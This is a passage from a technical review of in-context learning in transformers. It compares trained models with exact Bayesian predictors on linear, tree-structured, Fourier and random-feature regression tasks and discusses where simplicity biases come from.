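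The mixture's posterior mean minimizes the loss in each set-up below, but training does not always reach it. When Panwar and colleagues first trained on an equal mixture of dense and sparse linear functions, the model followed least squares on both. The dense functions had an output variance of 20 and the sparse ones only 3, so the dense prompts dominated the loss. The model learned both tasks when they rescaled the outputs to equal variance or drew 87% of the training prompts from the sparse task. Without a curriculum, a model trained on the 87% mixture still followed least squares after 500,000 steps, but had learned the sparse task by 800,000.

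### Why one layer can be enough for a Gaussian prior

These comparisons treat the transformer as a single function from prompts to predictions. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, by Ravin Raj and Gautam Reddy, examines how a network should spread the inference over its layers, which depends on the task prior.

Their theory uses linear attention, which has no softmax and simply averages a quantity over the examples. With standard normal inputs and a very long prompt, the average of output times input recovers the weights with some noise:

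$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k y_ix_i\;\approx\;w+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2I),\qquad \tau^2=\sigma^2/k$$

This is difficult because each layer can pass on only a few numbers. Each number is a measurement of $w+\xi$, projected onto a direction that the layer determines. To compare deep and shallow networks fairly, Raj and Reddy fix the total number of measurements, $M$. A deep network takes one measurement per layer, while a one-layer network takes all $M$ at once.

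Let the rows of $A$ be the directions measured so far. If the weights have a Gaussian prior with covariance $C$, their posterior covariance is

$$C-CA^\top\big[A(C+\tau^2I)A^\top\big]^{+}AC$$

The expected squared error is the trace of this matrix, which depends on the directions in $A$ but not on the measured values. For a single weight with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, the reading changes the posterior mean, but the posterior variance is about 0.0099 whether the reading is 0.1 or 3.

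Earlier measurements therefore don't help determine what a later layer should measure next. The best directions are the $M$ with the largest prior variance, and a network can fix them before it receives the prompt. One layer can therefore take all $M$ measurements and do as well as $M$ layers.

This argument holds only for long prompts. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that a linear-attention network of depth $L$, trained on standard normal inputs and weights, becomes equivalent to $L$ steps of gradient descent with the best step size. When a noise-free prompt has as many examples as dimensions, one layer leaves half the error, and the error tends to zero as depth grows. With unlimited examples, one layer is enough. Akyürek and colleagues used short prompts, so this result is consistent with their finding that only models with eight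 or more layers matched least squares.

Bordelon and colleagues add a second condition, that the input covariance stays the same from prompt to prompt. A single layer can then store a correction for it. If the covariance changes between prompts, extra layers help even with unlimited examples.

### The tree prior

Depth should help in the opposite case, when one reading affects which measurement is worth taking next. Statisticians have long studied this problem as experimental design. In *Info-Greedy Sequential Adaptive Compressed Sensing*, Braun, Pokutta and Xie (2014) choose each measurement to give the most information about an unknown signal, given the earlier results. If the signal has one positive entry and the rest are zero, their method measures the sum over half of the entries, keeps the half that contains the positive entry, and repeats. With 1,024 entries, it finds the positive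 one after about 10 halvings. For a Gaussian signal, the same principle gives measurement directions that can be fixed in advance.

Raj and Reddy built a prior with this branching structure. They take a binary tree of depth 8, with 255 branching points and 256 leaves. Each branching point is a coordinate of the weight vector, and each leaf is one possible weight vector. A path of left and right turns $s_1,\dots,s_8$, each +1 or −1, leads to the leaf

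$$w(s)=\kappa\sum_{m=0}^{7}\gamma^{m/2}\,s_{m+1}\,e_{s_1\dots s_m}$$

where $e_{s_1\dots s_m}$ is the coordinate reached after $m$ turns, $\gamma=0.5$ makes deeper coordinates smaller, and $\kappa\approx0.71$ gives every vector length 1. All 256 leaves are equally likely. Each vector has only eight nonzero weights, and the sign of each one shows where the next is.

A tree of depth 2 would have three coordinates, the root and its two children. A positive root weight means the $+1$ child holds the other nonzero weight, and a negative one means the $-1$ child does. An adaptive network measures the root first and then the correct child. A network that must choose both directions in advance can measure the root and one child, but half the time that child's weight is zero.

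It can also measure the two children together, along the direction $(e_++e_-)/\sqrt2$. One child has weight zero, so the reading still reveals the sign of the other, but the signal is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and the noise is the same. At deeper levels, this symmetric measurement covers more coordinates and its signal shrinks faster. The full tree, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, gives these signal sizes:

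| Turn to identify | Signal at the correct coordinate | Signal along the symmetric direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fifth | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Sixth | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The symmetric signal falls below the noise at the fourth turn, while the adaptive signal stays above it until the seventh. Knowing three turns leaves about 12% of the squared length of $w$ undetermined, and knowing six leaves about 1%.

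Noise is essential here because adaptive measurement helps when each number carries limited information. Braun and colleagues point out that, without noise, a single measurement with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on can reveal every entry of their signal. Symmetric measurements of the tree could likewise be combined into one number that identifies the leaf.

### Deep and one-layer models on the two priors

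Raj and Reddy trained three models with the same total number of measurements:

| Model | Layers | Measurements per layer | Feedforward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $M$ | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | $M$ | yes |
| C | 1 | $M$ | no |

In model A, a feedforward block before each measurement uses the results so far to set the measurement's direction. Further feedforward blocks in A and B turn the measurements into a prediction. Model C has none, so its weight estimate is a linear function of its measurements.

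All three models reach about the same error on a Gaussian prior, as the theory predicts, but their errors differ on the tree prior. Raj and Reddy compare the models with three reference strategies. They compute the errors of the adaptive strategy and the best fixed strategy from the exact posterior over the 256 leaves. The third strategy is a linear estimator, whose error can be computed from the prior covariance alone.

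Model C matches the linear estimator, which measures the directions of largest prior variance. That estimator is right for a Gaussian prior with the same covariance, but it uses its measurements on every branch near the top of the tree. With eight measurements, Raj and Reddy's formula gives an error of 0.18, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

Model B does better and matches the best fixed set of directions that Raj and Reddy could find. Feedforward blocks therefore help even in one layer, because they let the model estimate nonlinearly from the measurements.

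Model A beats this fixed strategy once it has more than about three measurements, when the symmetric signal becomes hard to distinguish from the noise. It does not match the adaptive reference, which measures the root, moves to the child indicated by the sign of the reading, and repeats. A rough calculation gives an error of about 0.02 for that strategy with eight measurements. Neither doubling the prompt length from 512 to 1,024 examples nor enlarging the feedforward blocks closed the gap. The adaptive reference is only a heuristic, so the gap to the best adaptive strategy could be larger.

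The fixed strategy may not be the best one either. Searching all 255 dimensions required too much computation, so Raj and Reddy searched only the coordinates in the first four levels and the symmetric directions, which together span 19 dimensions. Model B was not restricted this way and reached the same error. This makes it less likely that a much better one-layer solution exists, but training could have missed one.

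### Swapping the keys

Lower error is indirect evidence that model A adapts its measurements to the prompt. Raj and Reddy tested this by changing the measurements inside the network. In their architecture, a matrix of "keys" determines what each layer measures, and the feedforward block computes these keys from the earlier results.

They ran model A with eight layers on a donor prompt from one leaf and recorded the keys at every layer. They then ran it on a target prompt from another leaf and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced its keys with the donor's. They repeated this for different starting layers and for donors at different distances in the tree.

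The error rose sharply when the donor's path diverged from the target's near the root and the swap began in an early layer. It did not rise when the two leaves were close together or when the swap began in a late layer. If the network used the same directions for every prompt, the swap would have changed little or nothing. Raj and Reddy used donor prompts from the target's own leaf as a control.

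The pattern is hard to explain as general damage from tampering with the network, because every donor's keys come from an ordinary prompt and the harm depends on how far apart the leaves are and when the swap begins. The test therefore shows that early results affect later measurements and that the predictions depend on this. To show that the network follows the reference strategy of measuring one coordinate after another down the tree, one would still have to check whether the keys in each layer point to the coordinate that the earlier signs indicate.

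### Standard attention and larger budgets

The main experiments use an unusual architecture in which the examples' representations stay fixed across layers and each measurement is a single number. The prompts are also very long, with 512 examples for the tree prior and 4,096 for the Gaussian prior.

Raj and Reddy repeated the tree experiment with conventional linear attention and with softmax attention, limiting each head's output to one number. Errors were higher overall, but the deep model again began to beat the one-layer model at about the same number of measurements. Swapping keys in the conventional linear-attention model gave a similar pattern. The budget is less strict with softmax attention because a head can return a different number for each query instead of one number shared by all queries.

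These results show that a network's predictions can be far from the posterior mean for the whole prompt because too little information passes between the examples, even when the prompt contains enough to identify the weights. They leave open whether the standard 12-layer model in the earlier experiments uses adaptive measurement on sparse or sign-valued problems. That model's eight heads can together pass 256 numbers to each position in every layer, far more than in these experiments, and most of its tasks have only 20 weights, so adaptive measurement may bring it little benefit.

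## Fourier series with a fixed set of frequencies

The functions so far have all been linear in the inputs. Panwar and colleagues also trained transformers on nonlinear functions built from a fixed set of features, for which the exact Bayes predictor is still easy to compute. Their main example is the Fourier series, a weighted sum of sines and cosines. During training, the model must learn both the features, which are the same in every prompt, and how to find the weights, which change from prompt to prompt.

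### The task and its exact predictor

Each function takes a single number $x$ between −5 and 5:

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{n=1}^{10}\Big[a_n\cos\frac{n\pi x}{5}+b_n\sin\frac{n\pi x}{5}\Big]$$

The wave with frequency $n$ completes $n$ cycles over the interval, so the fastest wave has a period of 1. The 21 coefficients are independent standard normal draws, the inputs are uniform on the interval, and the outputs have no noise.

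Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of the 21 features at $x$ (the constant 1, ten cosines and ten sines), and let $w$ hold the coefficients. Then $f(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$, which is the noise-free Gaussian problem with $\phi(x_i)$ in place of $x_i$. For that problem the posterior mean is the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The exact Bayes predictor is therefore minimum-norm least squares on the Fourier features:

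$$\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top\phi(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ for every example}$$

The same prior has a description without weights. The function's values at any set of inputs are sums of the same Gaussian coefficients, so they are jointly Gaussian, and the prior is a Gaussian process. Its kernel, the prior covariance of the values at two inputs, is

$$\kappa(x,x')=1+\sum_{n=1}^{10}\cos\frac{n\pi(x-x')}{5}$$

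because $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$. For up to 21 distinct inputs, the minimum-norm fit is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the examples:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\kappa(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=K^{-1}y,\qquad K_{ij}=\kappa(x_i,x_j)$$

Suppose the prompt contains one example, with input 0 and output 5.5. Since $\kappa(0,0)=11$, the single weight $\alpha_1$ is 0.5. The posterior mean coefficients are 0.5 for the constant and each of the ten cosines, and zero for the sines. The prediction is 5.5 at the example's input, 3.4 at a distance of 0.25, exactly 0 at a distance of 0.5, and 0.5 at a distance of 1. One example therefore has little effect on predictions more than half a unit away.

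Under this prior, assuming smoothness gives much worse predictions than always predicting zero. A predictor biased toward smooth functions might fit the same example with a constant function of 5.5. Averaged over the posterior and over queries, that constant has a squared error of 36.7, compared with 12.0 for always predicting zero and 10.5 for the posterior mean.

A similar calculation gives the exact predictor's learning curve. After $k$ examples, $21-k$ directions in the space of coefficients are still unknown. A sine or cosine has a mean square of ½ over the interval and the constant has a mean square of 1, so for up to 20 examples the expected error lies between $(21-k)/2$ and $(22-k)/2$. Divided by the prior variance of 11, the error is 0.50 to 0.55 after 10 examples, 0.05 to 0.09 after 20, and zero after 21.

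### Errors of the trained models

Panwar and colleagues find that the standard 12-layer model's error is close to the exact predictor's on short prompts but less close on longer ones. They also trained two larger models for the same 500,000 steps, one with 18 layers and a width of 384 and one with 21 layers and a width of 512, and both came much closer to the exact predictor. By the usual count for this architecture, the three models have about 9, 32 and 66 million parameters. Depth and width increase together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

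The reference here is the exact posterior mean, and larger models approach it. This is better evidence than the sparse experiments gave that high-capacity transformers behave like the Bayesian predictor.

Long prompts are hard because random inputs leave gaps, even though any 21 distinct inputs determine all 21 coefficients in principle (−5 and 5 count as the same input, since every function in the class has the same value at both). With 21 random inputs, the widest gap averages about 1.7, which is longer than a full cycle of the fastest wave. Some functions in the class have more than 99.9% of their squared size inside a gap that wide and are nearly zero everywhere else. The exact predictor can detect such a function only from tiny differences in the outputs at inputs outside the gap.

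A network whose internal arithmetic is accurate to about 1% would miss those differences, and its error would stay above zero well past the twenty-first example. Even with 40 examples, the widest gap between inputs averages about 1.1. Limited precision would be expected to produce the 12-layer model's looser match on long prompts, and a larger network might reduce the problem by solving the equations more accurately. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. A simple test would be to train the 12-layer model on evenly spaced inputs, which leave no wide gaps and make the equations easy to solve. If the model then matched the exact predictor throughout, the irregular spacing would be the cause of the looser match.

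### Reading frequencies from the predictions

Error curves don't show which frequencies a model uses. To find out, Panwar and colleagues collect the model's predictions at many test inputs, as they do for implied weights, and apply a discrete Fourier transform to them. With $m$ evenly spaced test inputs $x'_j$ and predictions $\hat y_j$, the transform gives

$$\hat a_n=\frac2m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat y_j\cos\frac{n\pi x'_j}{5},\qquad \hat b_n=\frac2m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat y_j\sin\frac{n\pi x'_j}{5}$$

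for each frequency $n\ge1$. The sum $\hat a_n^2+\hat b_n^2$ measures the strength of that frequency in the function the model has predicted. The method needs more than 20 test inputs to keep the ten frequencies apart. With a finer grid it can also detect frequencies above 10, which the exact predictor never produces.

The transformer was trained only on functions with all ten frequencies, but the test functions have a top frequency $M$ between 1 and 10. For each $M$, Panwar and colleagues sample 10 functions and compare the frequencies in the transformer's predictions with those in the exact Bayesian predictor's. For $M=4$, both sets of predictions contain all ten frequencies at similar strength after two examples, but frequencies 5 to 10 have disappeared from both after 21 examples. Panwar and colleagues conclude that the transformer follows the Bayesian predictor and has no bias towards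 low frequencies.

The two-example result is good evidence for that conclusion. In the one-example case above, the exact predictor gives every frequency the same strength, and with two examples the strengths are still equal on average. A network biased toward smooth functions would give lower strengths to higher frequencies, even after so little data. However, ten functions are too few to rule out a slight trend with frequency. The read-out also discards phase, so two different functions can have the same strengths. Plots of individual predicted functions partly make up for this, because they show the transformer's curves lying close to the exact predictor's.

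The 21-example result shows much less about whether the model identified the function as belonging to a simpler class, with nothing above frequency 4. Because 21 noise-free examples determine all 21 coefficients, any method that solves the equations will find that the coefficients above frequency 4 are zero, whether or not it identifies the simpler class.

If the transformer recognizes a function's top frequency, this would show up on shorter prompts. A function with top frequency 4 has nine coefficients. By the parameter-counting rule for sparse weights, a predictor that treated each top frequency as a separate class would recover the function after ten examples. The minimum-norm fit would still be far off then. Treating the examples' features as random directions gives a rough estimate that about 30% of the fit's squared coefficients would lie above frequency 4. The two predictors therefore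 differ clearly on prompts of 10 to 20 examples.

This model would be wrong to infer a lower frequency band. Functions with a top frequency below 10 have probability zero under its task prior, so the exact Bayes predictor never gives them special weight. Inferring the band is optimal only when the prior mixes several frequency bands.

### Monomials and Haar wavelets

A second fixed basis consists of products of two input coordinates. With 20 coordinates there are 210 such products, including squares. Panwar and colleagues pick 20 of them, keep these fixed throughout training, and draw 20 new weights for each prompt. The prompts have up to 290 examples, and training uses no curriculum.

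Least squares on the 20 chosen products is the exact Bayes predictor and recovers the function after 20 examples. The other reference methods do not know which products matter:

| Method | Features | Order of error from 20 examples on |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the chosen products | 20 | lowest |
| Transformer | learned | second |
| Lasso on all products | 210 | third |
| Least squares on all products | 210 | above Lasso |
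| Least squares on all polynomials up to degree 2 | 231 | above Lasso |

The transformer closely follows the exact predictor and beats Lasso, which has to find the relevant products again in every prompt. The transformer must therefore have stored at least part of this selection in its weights. Transformers also did this on sparse problems whose nonzero weights always fell among the first ten coordinates. The match with the exact predictor is still imperfect, because the exact predictor's error is zero from the twentieth example on and the transformer's is not.

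Haar wavelets are step functions instead of smooth waves. Each is positive on one half of a short interval, negative on the other half and zero elsewhere, and the set contains wavelets at several scales. Panwar and colleagues find that the transformer's predictions again follow least squares on this basis, which gives the posterior mean when the weights are Gaussian.

This task can be easier than it looks. Suppose the basis contains the constant and every wavelet down to some smallest scale, 16 functions in all, scaled to equal mean square. Each function in the class is constant on each of 16 equal intervals. Standard normal weights make the 16 values independent, because the map from weights to values is a rotation followed by a rescaling. If an earlier example fell in the same interval as the query, the exact predictor repeats that example's output. Otherwise it predicts zero. A model could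 match this predictor by learning the interval boundaries and copying.

The parameter-counting rule also fails here. Sixteen examples determine the function only if they fall in 16 different intervals, which almost never happens with random inputs. After $k$ examples, the exact error is $(15/16)^k$ on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, so it is still about 0.13 after 32 examples.

### Random Fourier features

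The clearest failure among the fixed bases comes from random Fourier features, which are waves in randomly chosen directions. The $D$ features of an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates are

$$\phi_i(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2D}\,\cos(\omega_i^\top x+\delta_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,D$$

where each direction $\omega_i$ is a standard normal vector and each phase $\delta_i$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. Panwar and colleagues draw the directions and phases once, before training, and keep them fixed. Least squares on these features is again the exact predictor.

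The transformer does well with one input coordinate and 10 features, and with four coordinates and 4, 10 or 100 features. With 10 coordinates, it does much worse than the exact predictor for both 4 and 10 features, and its error hardly falls after about 15 examples.

These settings help separate two possible causes of failure. The network may have learned the wrong features, or it may have learned the right ones but be unable to infer the weights from the prompt. In the failed task with four features, there are only four unknown weights, which least squares can find from four examples. Transformers can fit 20 weights on ordinary linear functions and do well with 100 random features when the input has four coordinates. Learning the wrong features is therefore the more likely cause.

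The plateau also suggests that the network's features cannot represent part of the function, because the error from that part would remain however many examples the prompt contains. If the network had the right features but fitted them slowly, more examples should keep reducing the error. The plateau isn't proof, because a network could also plateau by making poor use of later examples.

The features themselves become much more complicated as the dimension grows. For standard normal inputs, one can split each feature into polynomial parts of increasing degree. For a given direction $\omega$, the share of the feature's squared size at degree $n$, averaged over the phase, is

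$$e^{-\|\omega\|^2}\frac{\|\omega\|^{2n}}{n!}$$

This is a Poisson distribution with mean $\|\omega\|^2$, which is $d$ on average. A feature of 10 coordinates therefore behaves roughly like a polynomial of degree 10. Averaged over directions, polynomials of degree 2 or lower capture 87% of a feature's squared size with one coordinate, 41% with four and only 5% with 10. A network that approximates the features with simple curves can get close with one coordinate but captures very little with 10.

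High input dimension alone does not cause the failure, because the transformer nearly matches the exact predictor on the monomial task, which has 20 coordinates instead of ten. But each monomial has degree 2 and so depends on at most two coordinates, whereas each random Fourier feature depends on all ten through a direction that the network has to learn.

Experiments also show that transformers can learn Fourier series in several dimensions. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) draws functions of three variables from a random Fourier series, with small output noise and prompts of 15 to 35 examples. A 12-block transformer with linear attention had a lower error than a local cubic estimator, which fits a cubic polynomial to the examples near each query. Cross-validation selected the estimator's bandwidth from ten values and its ridge penalty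 from six.

The local estimator is a weak reference for short prompts. A cubic polynomial in three variables has 20 coefficients, so with 15 examples the fit depends heavily on the ridge penalty. The estimator also has no access to the task prior, which the transformer learned from 640 prompts at every training step. The result shows that the transformer benefits from having learned the prior, but its predictions could still be far from the posterior mean under that prior.

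### Features or inference

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki also divide the task into features and inference in their theoretical analysis of how a transformer could solve it. Their model is a deep feed-forward network followed by a single linear-attention layer. Pretraining stores the most relevant basis functions in the network, and the attention layer uses the prompt to fit the weights of those functions. They prove that, with sufficient training, this model reaches the best possible worst-case error rate for broad classes of functions, and can improve on it because it learns from the training tasks which basis functions matter.

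*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) describes the same division for a standard prior in which outputs are noisy linear functions of a fixed representation of the input, with Gaussian weights. Lower layers compute the representation of every example, and upper layers run ridge regression on these representations. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) gives a construction for scalar functions in which early attention blocks build a matrix of polynomial features and a last block solves least squares.

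With random Fourier features of 10 coordinates, training apparently did not find a solution of this kind. The network had to learn the features from prediction errors alone, and until these are roughly right, a better method of fitting the weights does little to reduce the loss. Poor features could therefore also slow the network in learning to infer the weights, even though the regression itself is easy.

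The exact predictor's response to a single example offers a way to test the features almost on their own. After one example, for any fixed basis with Gaussian weights, the posterior mean is

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\kappa(x,x_1)}{\kappa(x_1,x_1)}\,y_1$$

where $\kappa$ is now the kernel of that basis. Moving the query while keeping the example fixed therefore traces out the kernel, up to scale, and the only inference needed is one multiplication. If the curve from the failed model differs from the true kernel, the model has not learned the right features. If it matches for many choices of $x_1$, the fault is more likely in how the model combines examples. One could check that second possibility by training a transformer on the feature values $\phi(x_i)$ in place of the raw inputs, which reduces the task to linear regression with four or ten weights.

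## When the model prefers low frequencies and simple functions

Panwar and colleagues found no clear preference for low frequencies in a transformer trained on one class of Fourier series. A transformer they trained on a mixture of Fourier classes does prefer low frequencies when it has few examples. They attribute this preference to the training distribution and conclude that transformers add no bias of their own. A short calculation confirms that the task prior already contains the preference, but showing that the network adds nothing to it is much harder.

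### A mixture of ten frequency bands

Functions in class $M$ contain a constant and the frequencies 1 to $M$, where $M$ runs from 1 to 10. For each training prompt, Panwar and colleagues pick one of the ten classes with equal probability and draw a function from it. They use a Fourier transform to find the frequencies in the trained model's predictions, as they did for the single class. Low frequencies dominate the predictions after a few examples, but with enough examples only the frequencies of the true function remain.

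Frequency 1 appears in all ten classes and frequency 10 in only one, so the prior favours low frequencies. How strongly depends on the scale of each class, which the paper describes inconsistently. In the text, every class has unit output variance, which means dividing the coefficients of class $M$ by $\sqrt{M+1}$. In the list of scaling constants, the divisor is instead the top frequency, $M$, which leaves an output variance of 2 for the lowest class and 0.11 for the highest. The table shows the average strength $a_n^2+b_n^2$ of each frequency under both versions.

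| Frequency | Classes containing it | Strength with unit variance | Strength with coefficients divided by $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.404 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.304 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.187 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.085 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Frequency 1 is 22 times as strong as frequency 10 with unit variance, and 155 times as strong with division by $M$. The ratio would still be 10 if all ten classes used the same constant.

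The exact Bayes predictor makes the difference larger still. After one example with output $y$, the posterior mean within class $M$ gives every frequency up to $M$ an amplitude of $y/(M+1)$. With unit variance, a single output carries no information about the class, so the predictor averages over ten equally likely classes. The amplitude of frequency $n$ is

$$\frac{y}{10}\sum_{M=n}^{10}\frac{1}{M+1}$$

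or $0.20y$ for frequency 1 and $0.009y$ for frequency 10. Since strength is the square of amplitude, the two strengths differ by a factor of almost 500. A transformer with no bias of its own would therefore show a strong preference for low frequencies on short prompts.

### How the marginal likelihood penalises flexible classes

The exact predictor weights each class by its marginal likelihood. A flexible class can produce many different sets of outputs, so it gives less density to any particular set. The prior therefore does not have to penalise complexity explicitly.

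Take two nested classes of linear functions with two inputs. In the simple class, the first weight is standard normal and the second is zero. In the flexible class, both weights are standard normal. The outputs carry noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the classes are equally likely beforehand. The prompt has inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the first output is 1. The answer depends on the second output:

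| Second output | Density under the simple class | Density under the flexible class | Probability of the simple class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.276 | 0.053 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.03 |

When both outputs are 1, the weights $(1,0)$ fit perfectly, and both classes contain them. The simple class is still 14 times as probable because it can produce only nearly equal outputs, while the flexible class spreads its density over the whole plane of output pairs. The simple class remains more probable when the second output is 0.8, two typical noise errors from the values it readily produces. At 0.5, the mismatch is large enough to make the flexible class more probable.

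With less noise, the simple class concentrates its density more tightly. Reducing the noise to 0.01 raises the odds in the first row from 14 to 141, and removing it makes them infinite, even though the flexible class still fits both examples.

The Fourier mixture works the same way. The larger classes can fit any function from class $M$, but they assign it probability zero. By the parameter-counting rule, the exact mixture posterior identifies the class after $2M+2$ noise-free examples, or 10 for $M=4$.

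### The gap to the exact mixture posterior

Panwar and colleagues compare the model with two least-squares fits instead of computing this posterior. One fit is given the true band, and the other uses all ten frequencies. The model's error lies between theirs. On prompts of fewer than 20 examples, it is well below the error of the fit that uses all ten frequencies, so the model has learned to infer something about the band.

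Even the exact predictor cannot always match the known-band fit, because it also has to infer the band. On a function with top frequency 4, it cannot be certain of the band before the tenth example. From then on, its error is zero, like that of the known-band fit, while the all-band fit still misses roughly half of the function's variance at 10 examples. Uncertainty about the band therefore cannot explain any error the model makes on these prompts after the tenth example.

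Panwar and colleagues average the errors over all ten values of $M$, which mixes avoidable and unavoidable error. The two can be separated at 20 examples, which are enough to identify every class up to $M=9$ and, for $M=10$, to rule out all the smaller ones. At that point the exact posterior gives the same predictions as the known-band fit across the whole mixture, so any gap between the model and that fit is a departure from Bayesian prediction.

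Such a gap could mean that the model's preference for simple functions is either too strong or too weak, since both mistakes raise the average error. If the model keeps some strength in frequencies 5 to 10 after ten examples of a function with top frequency 4, its preference is weaker than the exact posterior's. Its preference is stronger if it puts too little strength in the high frequencies of a function with top frequency 10. Telling the two mistakes apart would require comparing the model's coefficients with the exact ones separately for each $M$.

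Limited precision could cause the first mistake, because a model that cannot distinguish a zero coefficient from a small one will be slow to rule out the larger classes. So Panwar and colleagues' results show that the preference for low frequencies has the right direction, but not that it has the right size, which the claim of no added bias requires.

### Training weighted towards high frequencies

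If the preference comes from the prior, reversing the prior should reverse the preference. Panwar and colleagues built a second mixture in which class $n_0$ contains the frequencies from $n_0$ to a fixed maximum $N$. Every class contains frequency $N$, but only one contains frequency 1. With $N=5$, frequency 5 has five times the prior strength of frequency 1 if the coefficients keep their original scale, and 11 times if every class has unit variance.

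On short prompts, the trained model strongly favours frequencies close to 5. This is the best evidence for the inherited-bias account, because a fixed preference for smooth functions would have pushed the predictions toward lower frequencies. Any bias the network adds is too weak to overcome this prior.

But the model converged much more slowly than on the low-frequency mixture, and with $N=10$ it failed to learn the task, although it had no such difficulty with the same number of low-frequency classes. Panwar and colleagues acknowledge that the more complex distribution is harder to learn, but this fits poorly with their conclusion that transformers add no inductive bias. A difference in what a network can learn is a form of inductive bias, even if the network follows the prior closely after learning it.

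The failure has at least two possible causes. Rapidly varying functions may be hard for the network to represent. Or the low-frequency mixture may be easier to start learning, because a tenth of its prompts contain only a constant and one slow wave, and these prompts can serve as a curriculum. In the high-frequency mixture, even the smallest class consists of a fast wave.

### Half the weights or all of them

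*In-Context Occam's Razor*, by Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, studies the same question with linear functions. The simple class uses only the first $d/2$ input coordinates, and the complex class uses all $d$. The weights on the coordinates in use are standard normal, the outputs are noiseless, and each class supplies half of the training prompts. The researchers train the 12-layer model with $d=10$ and $d=20$ on prompts of 39 examples, then average their results over 2,000 test prompts.

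They compare the model's predictions with two minimum-norm least-squares fits, one restricted to the first half of the coordinates and one using all of them. On complex prompts, the model is closer to the full fit. On simple prompts with between $d/2$ and $d$ examples, both fits match the data perfectly, but the model is much closer to the restricted one. The fits differ enough for this comparison to be informative. With $d=20$ and 15 examples, the restricted fit recovers the true function, and the expected squared difference between the fits, divided by $d$ as in the paper, is 0.125.

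The table shows how quickly the exact posterior should come to favour the simple class when prompts are drawn from it. It gives typical odds for $d=20$, calculated by averaging the log odds over random prompts.

| Examples | Odds of the simple class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 8 | 12 to 1 |
| 10 | 135 to 1 |
| 11 | certain |

Two opposing terms produce these odds. The full class can always fit the examples with weights no larger than those the restricted class needs, which on average lowers the log odds by 2.5 at ten examples. But the full class spreads its outputs more widely, which raises the log odds by 7.4.

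The derivation in the paper's appendix reverses the first of these effects. It also treats the ratio of the two densities as finite when there are more than $d/2$ examples, which leads to the conclusion that the simple class is preferred when $d$ is large. With that many examples, the simple class confines the outputs to a subspace, so the exact posterior puts all its probability on that class for any $d$, which is a stronger conclusion than the paper's.

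A control experiment by Deora and colleagues is more informative about the source of the preference. They trained a model with $d=10$ on the complex class alone and tested it on simple prompts. A built-in preference for using fewer coordinates should have shown up here, but the model's predictions followed the full fit.

They find the same pattern with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. A model trained on chains of order 1 and order 3 predicts from the last symbol when an order-1 chain produced the prompt, and from the last three when an order-3 chain did. When GPT-4 is shown examples that fit both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", it follows the copying rule on new inputs.

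Deora and colleagues suggest that the preference may be inherent to transformers trained on diverse tasks. One reading is that diverse training data usually contain nested classes, in which case the marginal likelihood alone produces the preference and the transformer only has to approximate Bayes. The other is that the architecture produces it, but their own control is evidence against this. The GPT-4 result does not show which reading is right, because nobody knows GPT-4's task prior, and copying a bit is probably far more common in its training text than taking a majority of three.

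### Bias from the architecture or from limited training

Existing work gives good reasons to expect some added bias. *Spectral methods* (2026) reviews the evidence that deep networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function much faster than the high-frequency ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar order for data distributions, in which networks learn simple statistics before more complex ones. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes part of the preference to the architecture and finds that the choice of activation function is critical.

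These findings concern networks that fit a function by changing their weights, so they do not carry over directly to in-context learning. But for a fixed prompt, the network still computes its prediction as a function of the query, and if rapid variation is hard for it to compute, it could smooth out that variation.

In the Markov-chain experiments, limited training and limited model size also led models to prefer the simpler rule. A model with an embedding width of 30 learned the order-1 rule but not the order-3 rule, while wider models learned both. Models still learned the order-1 rule when only a tenth of the training sequences came from order-1 chains. As that share rose, the order-3 rule became harder to learn, and the models tended to use the order-1 rule instead.

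Panwar and colleagues found a related effect when they trained on a fixed list of weight vectors instead of fresh draws. In noisy linear regression with eight dimensions and between 128 and 2,048 vectors, the model first matched ridge regression, which is optimal for the full Gaussian prior. Later it moved towards the exact predictor for the list. So for much of its training, the model was not the Bayesian predictor for its own training distribution. Panwar and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model prefers simplicity and the Gaussian distribution was simpler for it.

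Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn this into a quantitative model. They treat a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, whose prior is the list of training tasks, and a generalising one, whose prior is the distribution that produced the list. After $N$ training steps, the log odds of memorising are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_{\mathrm{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\mathrm{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

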